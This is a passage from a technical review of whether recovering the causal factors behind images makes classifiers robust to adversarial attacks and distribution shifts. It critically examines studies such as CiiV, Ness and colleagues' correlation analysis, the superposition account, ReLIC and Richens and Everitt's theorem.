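With $\gamma = \lambda = 0$, only the first term remains and the method becomes ordinary adversarial training, so comparing the two shows what the causal part adds. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, the style terms raised accuracy from 51.9% to 54.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 83.6% to 80.4%. For a larger network under AutoAttack, they raised accuracy from 49.6% to 51.6%. An undefended network scores about 0% at this budget, so nearly all of the robustness comes from training on attacked images.

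In Zhang and colleagues' causal graph, the perturbation is a separate variable that acts on the finished image, outside both content and style, so it may not work through style. They assume that it does because people don't notice it. But people would also overlook a perturbation off the manifold, which need not correspond to any value of the style factors.

Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, propose a causal defence that needs no adversarial training. Their method, CiiV, shows the network the same image through masks that imitate the eye by sampling densely around one of nine centres and sparsely elsewhere. An extra loss trains the network to make feature strength proportional to how much of the image the mask reveals, so a mask showing 80% should produce features twice as strong as one showing 40%. Tang and colleagues expect the overall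 shape of an object to behave this way, but they expect small local patterns, such as a faint texture, to appear or vanish abruptly.

The mask is an *instrumental variable*, a standard tool in causal statistics. It varies independently of any hidden confounder and affects the answer only through the image, so the confounder can't cause the changes in the answer that follow changes in the mask. Tang and colleagues also assume that confounding patterns respond abruptly and causal ones in proportion, which they support mainly with intuition.

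The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Mini-ImageNet contains photographs in 100 classes, here reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Training of a ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 43.2 | 20.0 | 13.5 |
| CiiV | 43.2 | 23.1 | 8.7 |
| CiiV and adversarial | 54.2 | 32.0 | 19.3 |

These are strong results for a method that never trains on attacked images. On CIFAR-100, the masks without the causal loss gave 18.3%, so the loss accounts for only about 5 of the 23 points.

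One of CiiV's scores may overstate its robustness. When AutoAttack limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.5, CiiV kept 82.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, only four points below its clean accuracy, while the adversarially trained network fell to 55.5%. The two were level in the table above. CiiV's advantage may be real, or the masks may have prevented the attack from finding effective perturbations. Tang and colleagues ran several standard checks for this problem, including attacks with unlimited budgets, which reduced accuracy to 0% or chance as they should. Results from an attack that someone else designed specifically for the masks would be more convincing.

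They also built a toy dataset with known factors. Each picture contains a geometric shape, which determines the class, and blocks of colour that tend to accompany the shape but don't determine the class. Attacks on an ordinary network mostly altered the colour blocks, while attacks on a network trained with CiiV had to alter the shape. So attackers do exploit a spurious factor when it is conspicuous and the network relies on it. But because the dataset was built to contain such a factor, it can't show how much of the vulnerability on photographs comes from spurious factors.

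### Twelve networks and a correlation

A more direct test would check whether networks that better separate causes from confounders also better resist attack. Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023) tried this in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness* with four methods that split an image into a causal signal and a confounder signal. They trained each method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

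- CAMA is a kind of variational autoencoder with a separate encoder for manipulations of the image. It trains on shifted images.
- CaaM computes an attention mask. The features that the mask selects form the causal signal, and the complement forms the confounder signal.
- CausalAdv uses the orthogonal projections described above and trains on attacked images.
- DICE uses a reference classifier to find the pixels that matter most, blanks them out to obtain the confounder, and also trains on attacked images.

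Ness and colleagues used *distance correlation* to measure how strongly the causal and confounder signals depend on each other. For every pair of images, they computed the distance between the causal signals and the distance between the confounder signals, then measured how strongly these two sets of distances correlate. The result is 0 only if the signals are independent. In the next table, separation is 1 minus the distance correlation. Accuracy under attack is the average over seven attack settings, which combine three kinds of attack with different numbers of steps and ways of measuring the perturbation.

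| Method | Images | Separation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMA | MNIST | 0.92 | 95.6 | 81.8 | 13.8 |
| CAMA | CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 35.1 | 23.3 | 11.8 |
| CAMA | CIFAR-100 | 0.91 | 15.2 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| CaaM | MNIST | 0.02 | 99.6 | 18.3 | 81.3 |
| CaaM | CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 83.6 | 4.5 | 79.1 |
| CaaM | CIFAR-100 | 0.32 | 54.7 | 1.7 | 53.0 |
| CausalAdv | MNIST | 0.72 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 1.9 |
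| CausalAdv | CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 80.5 | 45.4 | 35.1 |
| CausalAdv | CIFAR-100 | 0.90 | 52.4 | 23.7 | 28.7 |
| DICE | MNIST | 0.74 | 99.1 | 97.0 | 2.1 |
| DICE | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 79.3 | 39.7 | 39.6 |
| DICE | CIFAR-100 | 0.20 | 52.1 | 22.3 | 29.8 |

Among these twelve networks, those with more separation tended to lose less accuracy (absolute correlation 0.820, p = 0.001). Ness and colleagues call this strong evidence that causally disentangled representations help robustness.

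The table doesn't support a claim that strong. CaaM has the lowest average separation and by far the largest drops, but it is also the only one of the three accurate methods that doesn't train on attacked images. Without its three rows, the correlation falls to 0.48, which could easily arise by chance with nine points (p ≈ 0.2). The twelve points also aren't independent, because each method appears three times. Averaging over the datasets leaves four points, and a correlation of 0.89 among four points has a p-value of 0.11.

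CAMA's drops are small partly because its clean accuracy is low. A network that gets 15.2% right before the attack can't lose more than 15.2 points. When Ness and colleagues used accuracy under attack instead of the drop, the correlation with separation was 0.43 and no longer significant. Dividing the drop by clean accuracy avoids this problem, and the correlation was still 0.72, but the objection about CaaM remains.

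CausalAdv and DICE make the most informative comparison because both train on attacked images. On CIFAR-100, their separation scores were 0.90 and 0.20, almost the widest gap between any two methods on that dataset, but their accuracies under attack were 23.7% and 22.3%. The accuracy gap was larger on CIFAR-10, at 45.4% and 39.7%, but both differences are small compared with the effect of adversarial training itself. After a certain point in DICE's training on CIFAR-100, separation rose while accuracy under attack fell, which Ness and colleagues say may be due to overfitting.

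Separation is also easy to achieve without recovering anything, because a confounder signal that contains only noise is independent of every causal signal. CausalAdv comes close to this case. Its confounder signal had an average distance correlation of only 0.13 with the image, and a decoder given that signal reconstructed the image hardly better than one given no information. Its high separation score is therefore little evidence that the network has distinguished the animal from its background. Ness and colleagues chose these measures because the true factors behind photographs aren't known, and they caution that four methods on three simple datasets can't settle the question.

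### What an attack changes

The causal defences assume that attackers exploit spurious associations. In a better-known account from 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks use *non-robust features*, patterns that look like noise to a person but really do predict the class, although a tiny perturbation can reverse them.

In the central experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", a photograph of a cat, for example, is perturbed slightly until a network classifies it as a dog, and is then labeled "dog". A whole training set is altered and relabeled this way, and a new network is trained only on the result. A person would call most of the labels wrong, yet the new network classifies unaltered photographs with good accuracy. The perturbations must therefore carry information about dogs that is also present in real photographs of dogs.

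Tang and colleagues accept that fragile features exist but find the definition circular, because it identifies a fragile feature only as something an attack can change. They and Zhang and colleagues interpret these features as confounders, but the results of the relabelling experiment don't require that interpretation. A fragile feature could equally be a faint trace of a true cause, which an encoder would have to amplify to recover the cause. In that case, recovery would preserve the vulnerability.

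Ang Li and colleagues replied in 2023 that these fragile features transfer poorly to self-supervised learning. If so, they are more like shortcuts that suit training on labels than general properties of the visual world, and a method that aims to recover the causes of images should rely on them little. But self-supervised encoders trained with SimCLR and MoCo v3 were easier to attack than their supervised counterparts. Either these encoders have fragile features of their own, or something else makes them vulnerable.

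Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network stores its features. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can store many more than 20 features if most are absent from most images. It does this by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlaps cause interference, which rarely matters because few features are active at once.

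An attacker can exploit small overlaps between features by weakly activating many features at once. Suppose 20 other features each overlap with the "dog" feature by 0.1, and the network ignores any dog signal below 0.15. One of these features at a full strength of 1 produces a false dog signal of 0.1, which the network ignores. If the attacker activates all 20 at a strength of 0.1, the false signals add up to 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2 and pass the threshold.

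Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 known features into 20 units and reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with 0. They trained 30 such networks on data in which a feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were easier to attack, apart from a dip where the features arranged themselves in opposite pairs. They then trained the networks on attacked inputs. This reduced superposition, and in one pair of networks that they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

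For photographs the evidence is less direct, because nobody can yet adjust superposition in a large network or measure it exactly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks more accurately than that of ordinary ones, which suggests less superposition. This inference isn't certain, because a representation that varies mainly along a few directions would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not its features overlap. In the last block of the ordinary network, clean images activated 126 features on average and images attacked with PGD activated 351. Images altered by a single-step attack activated only 128, although the theory implies some increase for them too.

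Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, and that it would also explain the relabelling experiment, because the interfering features that an attack activates are useful ones. Their evidence from small networks supports only the weaker claim that superposition can cause vulnerability. Models can also be vulnerable without superposition. The linear encoder $g_B$, which recovers one factor exactly but has stray weights on unused pixels, is easy to attack even though it has no superposition, since it has a single feature and a single output.

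In the small networks, recovery conflicts with robustness when a layer has fewer units than there are features. A layer of 20 units can store about 20 of the 100 features cleanly and drop the rest, or store more of them with interference. The theorems usually rule out this choice by assuming that the encoder has at least as many outputs as there are factors to recover. Nobody knows how many factors a varied collection of photographs has, but the number may well exceed an encoder's outputs.

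### Whether robust networks agree

Adversarial training might still recover the true factors in another way. Haydn Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that robust networks trained for the same task learn nearly the same representation, whatever their architecture or random starting point. If every robust network learned the same representation, it could plausibly contain the true factors.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested this on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of it, and CIFAR-10. They used four similarity measures to compare the models' last layer before the classifier. All four ignore rotations, reflections, shifts and changes of scale, which suits the question because these are among the differences that linear recovery allows.

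On the full ImageNet, more robust networks had more similar representations by all four measures. On the two smaller datasets, only one measure, which compares each image's nearest neighbours, rose reliably with robustness. Yet the more robust two networks were, the less often they predicted the same class for ordinary photographs. Klabunde and colleagues traced this disagreement to the final classification layer. When they replaced it with a newly trained linear layer, the networks' predictions matched more often, but the networks lost some accuracy and robustness.

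Another of their tests used *inverted images*, which they made by adjusting the pixels of a photograph of one class until a network gave it nearly the same representation as a target photograph of another class. With ordinary networks, the result still looked almost exactly like the starting photograph, but with robust networks it contained visible parts of the target, such as a fish's fins. On all three datasets, networks gave more similar representations to each other's inverted images as robustness increased.

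Robust networks thus seem to rely on features that are more visible and more alike across networks, because adversarial training penalises features that invisible changes can alter. But work by Nelson and colleagues on statistical identifiability shows that two networks can have similar features because both have dropped the same factor. These networks also learned from class labels, which reward them for dropping position and lighting.

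### Stability of the representation

Accuracy under attack records only whether an image has crossed a decision boundary. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) also measured how far attacks move an image's representation, relative to the typical distance between two clean images. This measure resembles the sensitivity score of Nern and colleagues, with a correction for scale. Ismalej and colleagues also checked how often a perturbed image still had its clean original among its ten nearest neighbours.

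Ismalej and colleagues trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three networks saw only clean images, and each of the others trained on one of three single-step attacks at one of five strengths. When each network faced the attack it had trained on, the ranking of the defences by accuracy was the reverse of their ranking by the geometry of their representations. Networks trained on what they call the $\ell_\infty$ attack lost the least accuracy, but across all attacks their representations moved the most. At the highest attack strength, only 30% of perturbed digits still had their original among their nearest neighbours.

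Much of this reversal occurs because the $\ell_\infty$ attack in this study is weaker than the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget, while the $\ell_\infty$ attack changes only the most sensitive pixel by that much and the others by less. At the same nominal budget, an undefended network lost 23 points of accuracy to FGSM and 5.5 to the $\ell_\infty$ attack, so networks trained and tested with the $\ell_\infty$ attack had an easier task.

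Under FGSM at the highest budget, the loss of accuracy and the movement of the representations ranked the networks in the same order. Undefended networks lost 86 points of accuracy and their representations moved by 0.41. Networks trained on the $\ell_\infty$ attack lost 72 points and moved by 0.30, and those trained on FGSM lost 33 points and moved by 0.21. Measuring the movement still added some information, since training on the $\ell_\infty$ attack reduced the movement by more than a quarter but the loss of accuracy by only about a sixth.

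## Recovered factors and changes in the data distribution

A distribution shift usually changes some of a scene's factors but not the mixing function $f$. The hares may stand on different ground or in different light, but the camera or renderer still turns the scene into an image in the same way. So an encoder that equals $f^{-1}$ on the data manifold still recovers the right factors from the new images. This makes recovery more likely to help against a shift than against an attacker, who can leave the manifold. Whether it does help depends on which factors the classifier uses and whether the encoder recovers them in the new scenes too.

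### Reading hue or reading shape

Suppose an encoder has exactly recovered a measurement of an animal's shape, $u$, and the ground's hue, $v$. A linear classifier must use them to tell hares ($y = 1$) from cows ($y = -1$), which are equally common. In the training data,

$$u = y + \eta_u, \qquad v = y + \eta_v,$$

where the noise terms are independent Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 for shape and 0.5 for hue. Hue is the more reliable clue, so the most accurate classifier gives it four times as much weight and answers with the sign of $u + 4v$. A second classifier uses only the sign of $u$.

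| Ground's hue in the test data | Accuracy with shape and hue | Accuracy with shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the animal, as in training | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| Unrelated to the animal | 53.9% | 84.1% |
| Matches the other animal | 9.0% | 84.1% |

Both classifiers use the same perfectly recovered factors. Recovery makes the second easy to build, but ordinary training on these data produces the first. Getting the second instead requires further information, such as data from places where hue and animal don't go together, or an augmentation that changes the ground's hue. Under the content theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, such an augmentation makes hue part of style, so the representation excludes it.

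If an encoder recovers the factors imperfectly, its average error can also rise on new data, even if the shift only changes how common each kind of scene is. Suppose its average squared error is 0.001 on the training data, and all of its errors occur in 1% of the scenes. If those scenes make up half of the new data, the average error rises to 0.05.

### New combinations of familiar factors

A harder shift combines familiar factor values in ways absent from the training data. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), using VAEs on rendered images. Highly disentangled models succeeded when the training set left out a single combination of all the factors, but the models failed when it left out every image that combined certain ranges of a few factors. They still failed when the researchers bypassed the encoder and supplied perfectly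 disentangled codes. The paper concludes that disentangled representations are "not sufficient" for the harder kinds of generalisation.

A decoder can fail to draw a new combination even if the encoder has recovered the factors. In *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), the same five researchers therefore examined the encoders. Their models were given two images and had to draw the first with one property, such as shape, copied from the second. This task encourages a model to keep the factors separate, and the models they analysed in detail typically scored above 0.95 for alignment between components and factors.

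The researchers removed a range of combinations of properties from the training data in each of three datasets. In dSprites, squares never appeared in the right half of the image, although other shapes did. In 3D Shapes, the pill-shaped object never appeared in blue or purple. In MPI3D, cylinders never appeared in one half of the vertical range. When the models were given these combinations, they usually got the position or colour right and the shape wrong, for example by redrawing a square as an ellipse. The encoders had also put the new images in the wrong place in the representation, often among images of combinations from training. The displacement was smaller on MPI3D.

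Montero and colleagues then trained the encoders alone, with labels, to output the true factors. These encoders were disentangled on their training images by construction, but they made the same kind of error on the missing combinations. The errors therefore can't be due only to unsupervised losses failing to recover the factors. Montero and colleagues tested the standard convolutional encoders used in this literature, and a different architecture might do better.

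The models did handle some missing combinations, namely new pairings of floor hue and wall hue in 3D Shapes, and of object shape and background colour in MPI3D. The two factors in each pair affect different pixels, so an encoder can learn to read the wall's hue from the wall and ignore the floor. But shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so the encoder has to learn how they interact. Two more specialised models also failed when the missing combination included shape. One had discrete components for factors such as shape, and the other was designed to learn the structure of transformations.

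*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2022), by Lukas Schott and colleagues, compared 17 learning approaches with different architectures and training methods and reached a similar result. According to Montero and colleagues, the models did moderately well on some artificial datasets, such as 3D Shapes, but much worse on more realistic images and harder tests. The paper's co-authors include Schölkopf, Locatello and von Kügelgen, who had argued for causal representations.

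Later work has not overturned these findings. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) describes the early evidence for disentanglement as not robust across levels of difficulty. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that some studies find no necessary link between disentanglement and generalisation, while others find a benefit in specific settings.

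### Why recovery can stop at the training range

A recovery theorem constrains the combined map $h = g \circ f$ only where training images can occur. Suppose an object's hue $u$ and position $v$ both range from 0 to 1, and no training scene has both above 0.5. One encoder returns $(u, v)$ for every scene. Another returns

$$\big(u - 2\max(0,\, u-0.5)\,\max(0,\, v-0.5),\;\; v\big).$$

The correction is zero for every training scene, so the two encoders have the same loss and the same perfect scores, including on new test images from the same distribution. But for a scene with $u = v = 0.9$, the second encoder outputs a hue of 0.58. More images from the same three quarters of the square would not reveal the difference.

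An encoder has the same kind of freedom with pixels that never vary, which an attacker can exploit. The error here needs no attacker and occurs on an ordinary rendered image. Zimmermann and colleagues rule out the problem by assuming that the factors cover the whole sphere, which leaves no corner empty.

Buchholz and Schölkopf point out that extrapolation depends heavily on the assumed class of functions. An *analytic* function, one that a power series can express, is fixed everywhere by its values on any small interval. A function that is merely smooth, with derivatives of every order, can take almost any values outside the observed region. Yet one can hardly tell from data which class a function belongs to. Recovery beyond the training range therefore has to come from restrictions built into the encoder. For floor and wall hues, it is enough for each output to depend only on its own part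 of the image. For squares on the unseen side, the encoder must apply to the right side what it learned about squares on the left.

### An invariance penalty on photographs

Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, tried to make contrastive learning more robust to shifts in style. They assume that content and style are independent and that only content affects the labels of later tasks. The probability of a label given the content then stays the same when style changes. Their method, ReLIC, treats augmentations as interventions on style and adds a penalty to the contrastive loss:

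$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} + \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(p^{a}\,\|\,p^{b}\big).$$

Here $p^{a}$ and $p^{b}$ are the probabilities the model assigns to each candidate partner for an image under two choices of augmentations, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty.

Unlike InfoNCE, the penalty depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong candidates. Suppose there are three candidates, and the true partner gets a probability of 0.8 under both choices. The other two get 0.15 and 0.05 under the first choice, and 0.05 and 0.15 under the second. InfoNCE is the same for both because it depends only on the 0.8. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.11, so ReLIC also pushes the model to keep its comparisons with the other images stable.

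Mitrovic and colleagues justify treating each image as its own class with a theorem about *refinements*, which are finer versions of a task. For example, naming dog and cat breeds refines the task of telling dogs from cats. The probability of "dog" is the sum of the probabilities of all dog breeds, so if a change of style leaves every breed's probability unchanged, it also leaves the probability of "dog" unchanged. Recognising individual images is the finest refinement. However, the theorem requires invariance under every change of style, and augmentations imitate only some of them.

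They trained ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet, added linear classifiers and tested them on two shifted datasets. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same classes. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as noise, and its error score is relative to an older network's. Lower is better in both columns. The target network is a second network like BYOL's.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-R (%) | Mean corruption error on ImageNet-C |
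|---|---|---|
| Labels | 63.9 | 76.7 |
| SimCLR | 81.7 | 87.5 |
| ReLIC | 77.4 | 76.4 |
| BYOL | 77.0 | 72.3 |
| ReLIC with a target network | 76.2 | 70.8 |

SimCLR is the closest comparison because it uses the same augmentations and nearly the same loss, without the penalty. ReLIC's error rate on ImageNet-R was 4.3 points lower than SimCLR's, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was only one point higher, so the penalty seems to help when the data distribution changes. ReLIC's advantage over BYOL was much smaller, at 0.8 points on ImageNet-R and 0.5 on ordinary ImageNet.

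Mitrovic and colleagues report that ReLIC is more robust than the supervised network, but this holds only for the corruptions. On ImageNet-R, the supervised network's error rate was 12 percentage points lower than that of the best version of ReLIC. Cropping and colour distortion can't turn a photograph into a sculpture, so ReLIC may never have been trained to ignore this change of style. The experiment also doesn't show whether ReLIC recovered content better than SimCLR.

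Two more recent experiments examine the link between recovery and distribution shift more directly. AdaSSL kept more of its recovery score than InfoNCE did when the distribution of artificial factors changed. However, Nelson and colleagues found that separating factors improved results only slightly on new microscope images.

### Predicting unseen interventions

Under stronger assumptions, recovery provably helps with a shift. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, consider recorded actions $A$ that influence the latent factors, which in turn determine both the observations and an outcome $Y$:

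$$z = MA + V, \qquad x = f(z), \qquad Y = \ell(z) + U.$$

Here $M$ is an unknown matrix, $\ell$ is an unknown, possibly nonlinear function, and $V$ and $U$ are noise. The task is to predict the average outcome of an action stronger than any in the training data.

To illustrate the method with one factor, let $z = A + V$ with standard Gaussian $V$, let the training actions be uniform between −1 and 1, and let $Y = \ell(z) = z^2$. The average outcome of action $a$ is $a^2 + 1$, so the correct prediction for $a = 3$ is 10. A regression of $Y$ on $A$ is fitted only to actions between −1 and 1, where many other curves match $a^2 + 1$. But the noise sometimes pushes $z$ as far as 3 even when the action is small, so the data contain information about $\ell$ at such values.

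Suppose an encoder has recovered the factor up to an affine map, as $\hat z = 2z + 5$. A linear regression of $\hat z$ on the action gives $2A + 5$, and the residual is $2V$. A second regression learns how $Y$ depends on $\hat z$. For $a = 3$, the first regression gives $2 \cdot 3 + 5 = 11$. The method adds each observed residual to 11, uses the second regression to predict the outcomes, and averages them to get 10, the correct value.

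Separating each factor up to an unknown curve would not be enough for this calculation, so linear recovery is more useful here. For example, if $\hat z = z^3$, the average of $\hat z$ under action $a$ is $a^3 + 3a$, which is 36 at $a = 3$. The best straight line through the training range has a slope of 3.6 and predicts 10.8.

The method can also handle a hidden common cause of the factors and the outcome, which makes $U$ depend on $V$. It predicts $Y$ from the sum of a function of the representation and a function of the residual. The function of the residual accounts for the influence of the hidden cause, so the function of the representation describes the effect of the factors themselves.

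Saengkyongam and colleagues also prove that an encoder recovers the factors up to an affine map if it loses no information about them and its average output is a linear function of the action. The result requires at least as many action variables as factors, and some regularity conditions on the functions and noise. In practice, they train an autoencoder and penalize departures from linearity.

In simulations with up to ten factors, the method was trained on actions between −1 and 1 and tested on actions between −3 and −1. Its errors were much smaller than those of a neural network that predicted the outcome from the action alone, and about as small as those of a version given the true factors. The simulations used lists of at most ten numbers rather than images.

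The theorem avoids the difficulty that Montero and colleagues found because it assumes that $V$ can take any value, so every combination of factors is possible during training. A new action only makes rare combinations common. A finite dataset will still lack some combinations, and predictions in the simulations were better when the training actions covered a wider range. Like A-JEPA, the method needs a record of the actions.

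### Robust prediction without recovery

Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, prove that searching for a representation that predicts equally well in every environment is not enough to find the latent causes $z$, even when causal relations stay the same under interventions. Their target $Y$ is a function $f_Y$ of latent causes plus noise, and the learner sees only $Y$ and images $x = f(z)$. The learner seeks the predictor with the smallest worst-case error over interventions that set all the latent causes to arbitrary values.

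The best predictor is unique on the data manifold. It first inverts the mixing function and then applies the causal rule, but one can divide these two steps in many ways. For any invertible map $\Psi$,

$$f_Y \circ f^{-1} = \big(f_Y \circ \Psi^{-1}\big) \circ \big(\Psi \circ f^{-1}\big).$$

If an encoder distorts the factors and a predictor undoes the distortion, the combination is exactly as robust as one whose encoder leaves the factors undistorted. Both combinations make the same predictions, so testing them in even infinitely many environments can't distinguish the two encoders.

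Requiring the final predictor to be linear does little to help recover the factors. If $Y$ is $z_1$ plus noise, a linear predictor works equally well with the representation $(z_1, z_2)$ and with $(z_1, z_2^3)$, because one target constrains only one direction of the representation. Bing and colleagues note that having at least as many targets as factors can solve this, though identification then no longer comes from invariance.

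They also observe that the ambiguity doesn't matter if the goal is only robust prediction. Robustness to these interventions therefore doesn't require recovering the individual causes. It may still be hard to achieve, because their result assumes unlimited environments and data, and a nonlinear predictor trained on a limited range needs strong further assumptions to extrapolate.

### From robustness to a causal model

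A result in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) may seem to conflict with this. It concerns an agent that makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The environment can shift through *local interventions*, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on its own value, or through random mixtures of such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred. If it makes the best decision under every such shift, its decisions are enough, for almost all environments, to identify the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility.

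The proof looks for the points where the best decision changes. Suppose an agent has to name an animal without seeing it and earns 1 for a correct answer. Left alone, 80% of the animals are hares. With probability $p$, an intervention replaces the animal with a cow, so a hare remains with probability $0.8(1-p)$. The best answer changes from "hare" to "cow" when this equals 0.5, at $p = 0.375$. An observer who sees only the agent's answers can find this point and work backwards:

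$$\frac{0.5}{1-0.375} = 0.8.$$

The observer can then repeat the test with the ground's hue fixed at different values. If the point of change moves, the ground influences which animal is present.

The result also holds approximately. An agent's *regret* is how far its average utility falls below the best possible. If regret is small under every shift, the observer can recover the probabilities with an error that grows in proportion to the regret, although weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt confirmed in 1,000 small simulated environments that the reconstruction became less accurate as regret increased.

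This is compatible with the impossibility result because Richens and Everitt assume that the relevant variables are already defined, whereas Bing and colleagues ask whether a learner can find those variables when it sees only an unknown function of them. Richens and Everitt prove that the agent's decisions contain the information in a causal model, but they don't claim that a network stores each variable in its own component.

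The theorem shows that an agent that is already robust has a causal model. It does not show the reverse, so it also does not support the hope that recovery brings robustness. The classifier that relies on $u + 4v$ has perfectly recovered factors but still fails when the ground changes.

Richens and Everitt do prove that causal knowledge makes robust decisions possible. With a causal model of all the relevant variables, one can compute the best decision under any known intervention, and small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret. But this requires much more than the recovered factors. Suppose half of all animals are hares, 90% of the animals on white ground are hares, and someone then paints all the ground white. If the ground determines which animals live there, "hare" will still be correct 90% of the time on white ground. If the animals choose their ground and had already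 settled before the painting, it will be correct 50% of the time. The recovered factors have the same joint distribution in both cases before the painting, so the right answer depends on the causal graph and on knowing that someone painted the ground. The result also doesn't guarantee that a trained classifier will make the decision one could compute from the model, or that its encoder will correctly identify the factors in a new combination.

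The original theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends it to decisions that do. Richens and Everitt list adversarial robustness among their examples of shifts. But the usual attack on an image isn't a local intervention in their sense, because the attacker chooses the change to each pixel based on all the other pixels.
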